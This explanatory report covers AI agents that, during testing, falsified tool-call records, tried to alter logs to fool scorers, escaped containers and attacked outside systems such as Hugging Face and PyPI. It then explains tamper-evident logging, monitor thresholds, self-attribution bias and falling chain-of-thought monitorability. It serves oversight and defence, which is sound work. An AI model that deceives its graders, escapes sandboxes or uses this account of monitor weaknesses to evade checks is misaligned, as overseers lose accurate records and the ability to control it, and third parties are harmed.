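These agents seem to have been unusually open in their chains of thought, although a model can leave its motives out. They wrote plainly about cheating, and a search found none that tried to disguise their reasoning from the scorer. OpenAI says it tries not to train models on their chains of thought, which removes one known reason for a model to hide its intentions. The researchers found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive human readers. But they relied on AI models for most of the reading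 and could not rule out that they had missed clearer examples.

### The falsified tool calls

The agents were much more willing to tamper with the rest of the transcript. At least 20% of the agents in the collection expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and an earlier count with looser criteria came to about half. Their stated aim was always to fool the scorer.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent successfully falsified tool calls, so the recorded command or result was not the real one. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST", so any reader can see that something is wrong. The agents also had to prepare before they could falsify a call, and the transcripts show those preparations.

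The figure of 96 is probably too low. The search that produced it missed some cases, including falsified calls by the agent that had founded the message board, and an earlier search for deception had missed the practice entirely. The researchers looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none. They acknowledge that a successful forgery might leave nothing to find, but argue that an agent was unlikely to go straight from crude tests to perfect forgeries, and that they would have expected to see some attempts in between.

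Many agents also wanted to alter the existing transcript, usually to remove the point where they first saw a flag. Some edited or deleted log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts the researchers read, which came from a different logging system. Some agents hoped to trigger a container reset for the same purpose. The researchers saw no sign that any succeeded, though a successful reset would have erased part of the evidence.

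OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, is more reassuring. It says that models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that no attempt the company observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see." Wijk and colleagues state that agents altered outputs in the transcripts the team was given. The team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

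Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps more than one record of a tool call. Its graders and monitors might read a log made elsewhere in the system that contains the real command and result. The researchers were only guessing that a grader would have used transcripts like theirs.

The two reports may also mean different things by tampering. An agent can edit a stored log, which destroys a true record. It can also make a tool return a false answer, which the logging system then records accurately. Neither investigation found a successful edit of the real logs after the fact. If OpenAI meant only such edits, its statement is correct but gives no reason to trust the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may also have been describing other runs, since the passage discusses training as well as testing and covers only the attempts that the company observed.

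OpenAI could settle the matter by comparing three records of each falsified call: the transcript the researchers read, the version a grader or monitor would have received, and a log of the command the machine ran. If the grader or monitor's version matches the command log, OpenAI's statement holds in full. If it matches the falsified transcript, a monitor would have been reading false results, and the statement holds only for edits to stored logs. A list of the attempts OpenAI counted would show whether the two reports cover the same runs.

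The third record would be the hardest to obtain. Some agents had broken out of their containers and taken control of the virtual machine, the simulated computer on which the container ran. They could have altered a log kept on that machine, so OpenAI would need one kept outside it.

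## Logs kept by the environment, and how tampering is detected

A command log kept outside an agent's virtual machine is one of several records that other systems can make of its work. Suppose the agent in the shop example copies customers' addresses into a file called "test_results" and uploads it to an outside storage service. Five systems could record the upload, and the table gives an invented but typical entry from each, starting with the system closest to the agent.

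| Where the record is made | What the entry might say |
|---|---|
| The agent's program | The agent used its command-line tool to "back up the test results"; the tool returned "done" |
| The container | A file-transfer program started at 14:02:10 and read "test_results" |
| The host's operating system | Process 4121 in container 7 read 48 megabytes from disk and opened a connection to an outside address |
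| The network gateway | Container 7 sent 48 megabytes to the storage service between 14:02:11 and 14:02:19 |
| The other party's server | The account "shop-backup" created a 48-megabyte file called "test_results" |

### What each position records

The log kept by the agent's program, meaning its scaffolding, is the easiest of the five to read and normally the only one that contains the agent's instructions and stated reasons. But it can miss whatever a command sets off in the background. If the agent runs a script that starts three other programs, the log may show only the script. Whoever runs the scaffolding can alter this log, and so can the agent if the scaffolding saves it in a folder the agent can edit.

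Logs inside the container list the programs that ran there and often keep error messages that the scaffolding cut. They contain nothing about events outside the container, and a reset can erase them. They are also easy to falsify, because agents often have administrator rights inside their containers so that they can install software.

Programs must send a request to an operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. In an ordinary container, these requests go to the host's operating system, which can log them even when the program prints nothing. The host's log contains much less detail about work done on other machines. If the agent deletes a table in a remote database, for example, the host may record only a short message to the database server. The host's administrators can edit the log, and so can an agent that breaks out of its container and takes over the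 host.

A network gateway is a machine that outbound traffic passes through. It can record the destination, time and size of each transfer, but usually not the contents, because most traffic is encrypted. It also can't record activity that stays on the host, and its log can show the wrong sender when traffic is relayed through another machine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet through OpenAI's package store, so a gateway would probably have listed the store as the source. An agent would have to break into a separate machine to alter the gateway's log, though the network's administrators could alter it easily.

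The other party's server records what arrived. In this case, the storage service could open the file and find addresses in it, unless the agent had encrypted it. The service would not know what the agent did beforehand or what the engineer had asked for. The service's staff can edit its log, and so can an agent that gains control of the server. Overseers need the service's cooperation or a legal order to read the log.

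The last four entries can't show that the upload was a theft, because a legitimate backup would have produced the same ones. The operating system records processes, files and quantities of data, and these would be the same in both cases. The upload was legitimate if the engineer asked the agent to back up that file to that account, but only the agent's program would have a record of that request.

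Matching the other four logs to the transcript can take a lot of work. A single command that installs a software package may open thousands of files, and several agents may share one host, so timestamps are often not enough to tell which tool call caused an event. The scaffolding can solve this by numbering each tool call and attaching the number to every program the call starts, so that the host can log it too. If an agent found another way to start a program, the resulting events would have no number, and an investigator could start with those.

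### Chaining the entries together

At each of these positions, at least one administrator can alter the log. Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, meaning a reader can detect changes, but it cannot prevent them. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value, often 32 bytes long. The same text always gives the same value, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value under a good modern hash function.

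In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the hash before it. If H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, then

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i),

where h(0) is an agreed starting value. The table shows a log of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. In the right-hand column, an intruder has changed "48 megabytes" in the second entry to "48 kilobytes" and recalculated the hashes.

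| Entry | Original hash | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read "test_results" | 7c1a | 7c1a |
| 2. Sent 48 megabytes to the storage service | e409 | b3f6 |
| 3. Deleted "test_results" | 52bd | 19d0 |

If the intruder changes only the words, a check of entry 2 fails, since the new text gives b3f6 and the log still contains e409. If the intruder replaces e409 with b3f6, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because entry 3's hash was calculated from e409. Once the intruder replaces that hash as well, the log passes every internal check. The log now ends in 19d0, but an overseer will know that something has changed only if they saved the original final hash, 52bd, on another machine.

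A saved hash protects only the entries up to that point. If the overseer last saved e409, an intruder can delete entry 3 and leave a valid log of two entries. This is a problem because an intruder often most wants to remove the latest entries, which describe the break-in.

### Keys that the logging machine destroys

The overseer can leave fewer recent entries unprotected by saving hashes more often, but some machines are offline for long periods. Until the next save, the logging machine can help protect each entry by adding a message authentication code, a tag that nobody can produce without a secret key. A single permanent key gives little protection, though, because an intruder with administrator rights can usually find it in the machine's memory and forge tags for old entries.

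A machine can protect its past log entries by changing its logging key after every entry and destroying the old one. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described the resulting property, forward integrity, in a 1997 technical report. An intruder who takes over the machine cannot secretly change what it logged before the takeover. Their later paper, *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001), applies the same idea to audit logs and random number generators. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) gives a method that takes little computation, for logs on a machine that an attacker might capture. Schneier and Kelsey first presented it in a conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

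In a simplified version of their method, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere both start with the key K(1). The logging machine uses K(1) to tag entry 1, calculates K(2) = H(K(1)), where H is a hash function, and destroys K(1). It tags entry 2 with K(2), and so on. An intruder who arrives just after entry 3 will find only K(4). Nobody can run H backwards, so the intruder cannot work out K(2) and forge a tag for a new version of entry 2. The trusted machine still has K(1), so it can calculate every later key and check every tag.

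The changing keys also make it harder to hide the deletion of entries from the end of the log. If the intruder deletes entry 3 and continues the log, the next entry will be in third place but have a tag made with K(4), and the trusted machine will detect the mismatch. The intruder could instead stop the log after entry 2. However, Schneier and Kelsey's method ends a completed log with a closing record, and the intruder could not forge one in third place without K(3). A log with no closing record is suspicious, though the machine keeping it may have crashed.

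The method doesn't protect entries written after the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey write that the machine will then log whatever the attacker wants. A careful attacker, they add, might record a fake attack hours after the real one to mislead investigators about when the machine stopped being trustworthy. In a 2006 email quoted in the mailing-list thread *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey repeated the warning that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written."

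For a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted one, Schneier and Kelsey recommend the simpler method of sending each entry there as soon as the machine writes it. Many agents run in data centres where this is easy. Sending entries away also preserves their text, whereas a hash or a tag can reveal that someone deleted an entry but cannot restore it. If a machine is often offline, the designer has to decide how often it should report, based on how soon an attacker might take it over. A machine running an agent that is actively looking for ways out of its sandbox needs to report much more often than an office computer.

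Changing keys have another weakness when the developer is under suspicion. Anyone who has the first key, K(1), can check the log but can also rewrite it from the beginning with valid tags, so if the developer keeps K(1), a regulator has to trust the developer. Digital signatures partly solve this because one key makes a signature and a different, public key checks it. The regulator could then check the log without being able to forge it, but the developer could still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

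### Proofs for people who do not trust the log's owner

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the log's owner may be dishonest. The owner has to publish a short signed summary each time the log grows, and prove to outside auditors that the log still agrees with the earlier summaries. With a hash chain, these proofs are very long, because an auditor has to work through everything logged after an old entry to check that it leads to the latest hash.

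A Merkle tree makes the proofs short. The log's owner hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The owner repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash is left. This hash, called the root, depends on every entry in the log.

A log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20 rounds of pairing, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. To prove that an entry is in the log, the owner supplies the 20 hashes that were paired with it, one from each round. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the first of the 20, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final value matches the published root, the entry belongs to the log. With 32-byte hashes, the proof is 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach give proof sizes of 3 kilobytes for their prototype and 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

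A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The saved root covers the left half of the new tree. The owner sends the hash that covers the right half, and the auditor hashes the two together. If the result matches the new root, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the first four entries. Other sizes can need more hashes, but the number grows slowly as the log gets longer.

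Crosby and Wallach also extend the tree so that an auditor can search the log and check that the owner has left nothing out of the results. For example, a program could mark every entry that describes a transfer to an outside address. Each hash higher in the tree then carries a mark if any entry below it has one. The owner can skip unmarked branches when answering a search, and the auditor can confirm that they are unmarked. This would suit a developer that has to give a regulator records of all an agent's outside transfers but wants to keep the agent's other work confidential. The search will miss any transfer that the program failed to mark.

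### Comparing what different readers have seen

A dishonest owner could keep two logs, giving the shop the true one and a regulator one that omits the upload of customers' addresses. Each log could have its own root and pass every proof, so the shop and the regulator would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

An outside witness can make that comparison routine. The witness receives each new root, asks for a proof that it is consistent with the last one, and signs it or keeps a copy. Readers accept only roots that the witness has approved. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors pass roots to one another, or that the owner publish them somewhere public, such as a newspaper. The method works only if at least one auditor is honest and every root has some chance of being checked. An owner who knows that a root will never be checked can tamper with the entries it covers without being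 detected.

The web already uses public logs of this kind. When a browser opens a secure page, it relies on a certificate to confirm that the server belongs to the site. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and a wrongly issued one can let an impostor pose as a bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, IETF draft, 2021) specifies public logs in which anyone can look for suspect certificates and check that the logs themselves are in order. Under this draft, the log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to supply it is evidence that the log is not working correctly.

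Laurie and colleagues intend browsers and other programs eventually to reject any certificate that is not in a log, so an authority would have to log its certificates for them to be useful. The same arrangement could work for agents. If the shop's payment company refused any refund request without a receipt from an outside log, an agent could not issue an unlogged refund through that company. This would not help with the storage service in the example, which accepts uploads from anybody.

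### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these methods in a prototype for AI agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and creates an entry with eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the automatic rules that checked it, and their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the documents and tool results the agent had used
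- the versions of the software
- any other agent that had delegated the task

The recorder leaves out the chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that reasoning text varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Omitting it makes the recorder more practical to use across companies, but an investigator would lose the kind of evidence that best explained the agents' motives in the Hugging Face attack.

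The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch of, say, 100 entries. It then combines the root of that tree with the previous batch's value and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Two companies in a dispute can check the log against the blockchain, so they do not need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Only hashes go on the blockchain. The operator can encrypt the full entries, store them separately, and give an auditor the keys to only some of them, for example three out of a thousand.

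The researchers tested four kinds of tampering at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. They edited entries, deleted them, swapped their order, and created a fork, which is a second version of the log that splits off from the first. The table shows how many of the ten attempts at each kind of tampering each version of the recorder detected, with plain logging detecting none.

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published hashes |
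|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorder | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hash chain did not detect when the last entry was edited or deleted, because no later entry depended on it. The Merkle tree detected both because the recorder had already sealed the final batch. Forks went undetected until there was a published hash to compare them with. There were no false alarms, but this was a single run on artificial logs, and the results follow almost directly from the mathematics. They are good evidence that the program works as intended, but little evidence of how it would perform against an agent trying to evade it.

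The full system adds little overhead to plain logging, typically about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper's abstract gives the added overhead as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but the detailed results show that these are totals, which include the 20 microseconds and 272 bytes that plain logging already took. Preparing a hash for publication takes about 30 milliseconds once per batch, and the recorder could do this in the background. On five real recordings of a coding agent, with 38 events in total, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

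Publication costs more, and the price depends on where the operator publishes. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the researchers estimate $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite entries before the next publication. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the price on the cheaper network to about $23. These estimates assume fixed fees and currency prices. The researchers note that a company that only wants to check its own agents can manage with a hash chain and storage that does not allow changes. They add that two companies that already agree on an auditor may find another service cheaper and simpler.

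An operator can still defeat much of the log's purpose. It can delay publication to gain time to rewrite the latest entries, unless somebody outside is watching for late hashes. It can also lose or withhold the stored entries, leaving the blockchain to prove that a record existed but not what was in it. Most importantly, the recorder doesn't log actions that bypass it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals, and that nobody can tell from the log alone whether an event is missing from a batch.

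### Unchanged, but possibly false or incomplete

If a tamper-evident log passes its checks, the entries covered by a saved or published hash are the same, and in the same order, as when someone outside the owner's control received that hash. This assumes that the hash function is sound and that the reader has the genuine saved hash. An entry may still have been false when the system wrote it. If an agent makes a tool return a false result, as some did in July 2026, the log will preserve that result. The log may also omit some of the agent's actions.

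Sequence numbers can reveal missing log entries. If the network gateway numbers every request it forwards and the log goes from 311 to 313, the entry for request 312 was lost or deleted. The numbers have to come from a system that the action cannot bypass. If the agent's own program assigns them, an action taken outside that program gets no number and leaves no gap in the log.

A heartbeat is an entry that a system writes at regular intervals, perhaps once a minute, to show that logging is still working. Without heartbeats, a quiet hour at the end of a log looks the same as an hour whose entries someone has deleted. If the heartbeats stop at 14:02, the overseer knows when to start looking, though a crash would also stop them. An intruder who controls the logging machine can keep writing heartbeats while leaving out all other entries.

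The most useful way to check that a log is complete is usually to compare it with another party's record of the same events. Suppose the shop's gateway lists 212 requests to its payment company on a given day, and the payment company lists 215. The three extra requests may have bypassed the gateway, somebody may have deleted them from its log, or the two companies may have recorded them on different dates because their clocks differed around midnight. Comparing the records does not show which one is wrong, but it identifies the three requests to examine. Wijk and colleagues used the same principle when they traced messages on the agents' board back to the agents' transcripts.

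Matching two companies' logs works best when both record the same request number. Otherwise an investigator has to compare times and sizes, and an agent could hide one large transfer among many ordinary ones. Matching totals are also weaker evidence if both companies keep their logs with the same cloud provider, because a single intruder or fault could affect both sets of logs.

Schneier and Kelsey also extend their method to make records harder to change later. Two machines, such as the shop's and the payment company's, exchange their latest hashes, and each writes the other's into its own log. If the shop later rewrote an entry from before the exchange, its new hash would no longer match the one in the payment company's log. To hide the change, the shop would need the company's help or would have to break into the company's systems.

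Special hardware may eventually provide a stronger guarantee. Some processors can give an outsider signed evidence of which program they are running. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the gateway for tool calls on such a processor, so an auditor could confirm that the operator had not replaced the program with one that skips entries. They have not built this, and they acknowledge that an attacker might steal the processor's signing key or find a route outside the protected area.

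### The logging duty in European law

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three uses the logs must serve: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

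*Article 12*, on a website that tracks the Act, gives two start dates for the duty after a 2026 amendment. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It starts on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would probably come under the first date. The shop's programming agent would probably not count as high-risk.

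Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. A provider could presumably meet it with an ordinary log that its own administrators can edit. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log contents, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. Many serious failures there come from confusion over who delegated a task or who was supposed to check it. The recorder's entries for approval and delegation would cover some of this, but an approval entry cannot show whether the person read the request before approving it.

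## Separate AI models as monitors

Agents produce far more records than people can read. The Hugging Face attack left about 1,300 transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues report that many ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Developers therefore leave most of the reading to monitor models. A monitor is usually a language model with written instructions. It receives a record of an agent's work, a description of the agent's task and permissions, and a list of behaviour to look for, and it returns a score, often with a short explanation.

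### What the monitor reads

When the shop's agent uploads the customers' addresses, a monitor that reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, might find the agent's plan there, or it might be misled by a false explanation. A monitor that reads only the tool calls and their results mostly avoids that risk, but it has less evidence of what the upload was for.

A monitor can also read system telemetry, such as the gateway's log, as Hugging Face's language model did in July. It could then detect an upload missing from the transcript, but it would still need the transcript to judge the upload's purpose.

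OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that use another input, the agent's internal activity. Small detectors called activation classifiers inspect the numbers that the model calculates while producing each token. These numbers might reveal a plan that the agent never writes down. But people can't read them like text, so a classifier's alarm is hard to check without other evidence.

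### Setting the threshold

The developer has to decide which scores should raise a flag. Suppose its agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are violations. The monitor detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions. It will catch nine violations and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so the chance that a flagged action is a violation is

P(V | flag) = 9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

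Because violations are rare, fewer than one in a hundred flags marks an actual violation, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless actions. If a person needs five minutes to examine each flag, reviewing one day's flags takes 84 hours.

A higher threshold reduces the work but misses more violations. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a monitor that scores each action from 0 to 10. The second row is the example above.

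| Flag actions that score at least | Violations caught, out of 10 | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 23% |

A developer can produce such a table by running the monitor on actions that people have already labelled. If its staff can examine about a hundred flags a day, it will choose a threshold of 8 and miss four in ten violations. That choice is only as good as the labelled examples, because the table will be wrong if the monitor behaves differently on the agents' real work.

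False alarms also add up over a long run. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per action and errors are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A rule that stopped every run at its first flag would stop most long runs. Intrusions usually take many steps, so the monitor could instead score the whole sequence and wait for several suspicious actions, but the agent would then get further before anyone intervened.

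Another solution is to use a cheap monitor first and a more expensive one only on the actions the first one flags, about 1,000 out of a million. If the second monitor keeps 90% of the real flags and rejects 99% of the false ones, about eight real flags and ten false ones will remain, which a person could easily examine in a morning. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent errors.

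### Live monitoring at OpenAI

A live monitor reads a run while it is in progress. Some check an action before it happens. The "auto-review" mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a second model check any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then either blocks a risky call or prompts the user to confirm it. Other live monitors raise an alarm soon after the action, which doesn't delay the agent but allows some harm to occur first.

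In the system OpenAI described on 18 August 2026, activation classifiers check every token the agent produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators read the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

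OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,009 flags in the earlier example would take more than 500 staff hours a day, so a developer can apply this rule only to a small number of severe alerts. According to its technical report, OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

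The rule addresses a failure that better detection alone would not have fixed. After the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff let a run continue. The rule would have required them to pause it, because the alert was not false.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, although the figure varies a lot. The company requires monitoring for all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) extends monitoring to all tool use by outside customers.

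### Would the monitors have caught the July attack?

OpenAI makes two claims about how its monitors would have performed in July. In preliminary experiments, it found that auto-review "would have flagged most of the dangerous actions" in each run it tested. It also says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

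Both claims are plausible. One agent that found the message board wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which would have been hard for a monitor to miss. But both claims rest on tests made in hindsight. OpenAI ran auto-review on runs it already knew were part of the attack. A monitor that flagged everything would also have passed that test, and OpenAI gives no rate of false alarms on ordinary work.

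OpenAI also acknowledges that hindsight helped it detect this type of behaviour more reliably when it reviewed past runs. If the current monitor benefits from that review, its success on the July transcripts is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack. A better test would fix the monitor's instructions and threshold in advance, run it on new work with unfamiliar violations, and count false alarms as well as catches.

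### Searching old runs

In a retrospective review, a monitor reads runs that have already ended. It can take its time, see how each run turned out, and look for problems that nobody knew about at the time. It can't prevent the original harm, but it may help victims limit the consequences.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found its own incidents in this way. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its old hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations from test environments that were supposed to have no internet access. Irregular,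 the firm whose exercise led to the Gemini intrusions, had supplied these environments too.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. The only warning therefore came from the transcripts, and not until someone decided to search them.

One of the runs contained clues that a live monitor could have used. Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It reasoned in its chain of thought that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. It spent a long time trying to get a phone number and an email address to open an account. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An alert during the preparations could have prevented the publication,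 and one sent 30 minutes afterward might still have protected some of those systems. Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system. SecurityWeek reports that the incident was in a separate batch of transcripts that Anthropic had left out of the search and came across in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecurityWeek says only that it found none of comparable or greater severity. The problem with the first search was less the monitor's judgement than which transcripts it was given.

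In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. The office also pressed Anthropic for evidence from outside the transcripts. The request was reasonable, although server logs couldn't settle whether Claude really thought it was in a simulation.

### When a model judges its own action

Developers sometimes use the same model as both agent and monitor. The simplest way is to continue the agent's conversation and ask the model how risky its last action was. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring this way can make the model much too lenient.

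They compared three formats. In the fresh format, a new conversation begins and the user supplies the action for the model to score. In the follow-up format, the action appears in the model's own previous reply, and the user then asks for a score. In the single-reply format, the model produces the action and scores it in the same reply. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mainly on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks:

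- programming problems for which automatic tests can show whether the model's patch, or change to the program, works
- similar problems with planted comments that tell the model to write insecure code, from which the researchers kept only the patches that obeyed
- 200 prepared scenarios of computer use, half of them involving phishing or scam emails
- an office email assistant that faces replacement and is able to leak confidential documents

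On the first set, a good monitor should score working patches above broken ones. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch scores higher than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing would give 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the fresh format, 0.92 in the follow-up format and 0.89 in the single-reply format. Scores rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so the monitor's leniency increased most on the patches it needed to catch.

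In one test with planted comments, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve an insecure patch. In the email tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the fresh format, but at 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling a model that it wrote a patch did not by itself cause the bias toward leniency. Khullar and colleagues tested this by keeping the fresh format and changing only the stated author of the patch, which was the monitor itself, another model or nobody. Each model's average scores typically stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. The large shifts appeared when the action was part of the model's own side of the conversation, especially if the model had really produced it.

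This makes the bias easy to miss in testing. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches almost perfectly, scoring 0.99, even when the conversation presented them as its own work. A developer that tested its monitor on a fixed collection of other models' actions could conclude that the follow-up format was safe and set a threshold that would let through far too many of the agent's real violations. However, the bias also appeared in the prepared computer-use scenarios, even though the monitors had not written them.

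Starting a new conversation helped and is inexpensive, while giving the model more room to reason did not help consistently. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in an agent's day-long run is still unknown, and not every model showed the bias in every setting. Even so, the results are a good reason not to rely on an agent's assessment of its own last action, even if the model isn't deliberately trying to protect itself or other agents.

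### GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator

In METR's investigation of the July attack, Wijk and colleagues also relied on a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse transcripts that included some from the same model. In their larger collection, 122 of the 1,196 transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol and the others from OpenAI's unreleased research model. The format bias that Khullar and colleagues measured should matter less here, because GPT-5.6 Sol was reading records of other runs and not its own earlier replies, but other problems appeared.

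The researchers gave the analysts broad questions, and the analysts often started many more copies of the model to divide up the work. Together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI provided credits for the work, worth about $400,000 at its usual prices. The analysts made some plain mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two collections of transcripts that did not exist.

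The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For the malicious change that an agent had labelled as network diagnostics, the first analyst failed to make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, and it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the code's owner might have approved it too. The researchers saw no outright lie in either answer, but someone who read only these summaries would have judged the agent far too kindly.

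Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied or deliberately misled them in some of its analysis. They had no specific evidence that it had, but doubted they would have noticed. In July, the same model had knowingly helped other agents do forbidden things, and the researchers thought that reading about this might make it more likely to cooperate with those agents again.

Critics objected that an investigation should not depend on a model that had taken part in the incident. They argued that this method would have failed badly if the models had really been working together against their overseers. Wijk and colleagues had already defended the use of AI in their report. They expected that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but considered a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the six days they spent at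 OpenAI.

A rough calculation supports using AI models as monitors. A transcript of a million tokens contains perhaps 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one reader more than 30 years of full-time work.

This answers the objection to using AI, but not to using this particular model. A model from another developer would have had no part in the attack. To use one, OpenAI would have had to show confidential transcripts to a competitor or let the researchers run an openly available model on OpenAI's own machines, and that model might have been less capable.

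The investigators could also trust some of the analysts' answers more than others. When an analyst matches a message on the board to the tool call that posted it, a person can compare the two in seconds. A summary of an agent's motives is much harder to check, because the evidence may be scattered over millions of tokens. Better instructions improved the results somewhat. Asking the analysts for exact passages where possible would make the remaining errors easier to find.

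### Astra's chain of thought

Many of these monitors rely on agents to write down what they are thinking. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has strengthened that warning.

Chain-of-thought monitorability is the extent to which a model's written reasoning contains incriminating information about its own misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this definition from the system card, or safety document, for OpenAI's Astra model. The card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output, so shorter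 answers don't fully explain the decline.

Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this ability, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This control makes it easier for a model to leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

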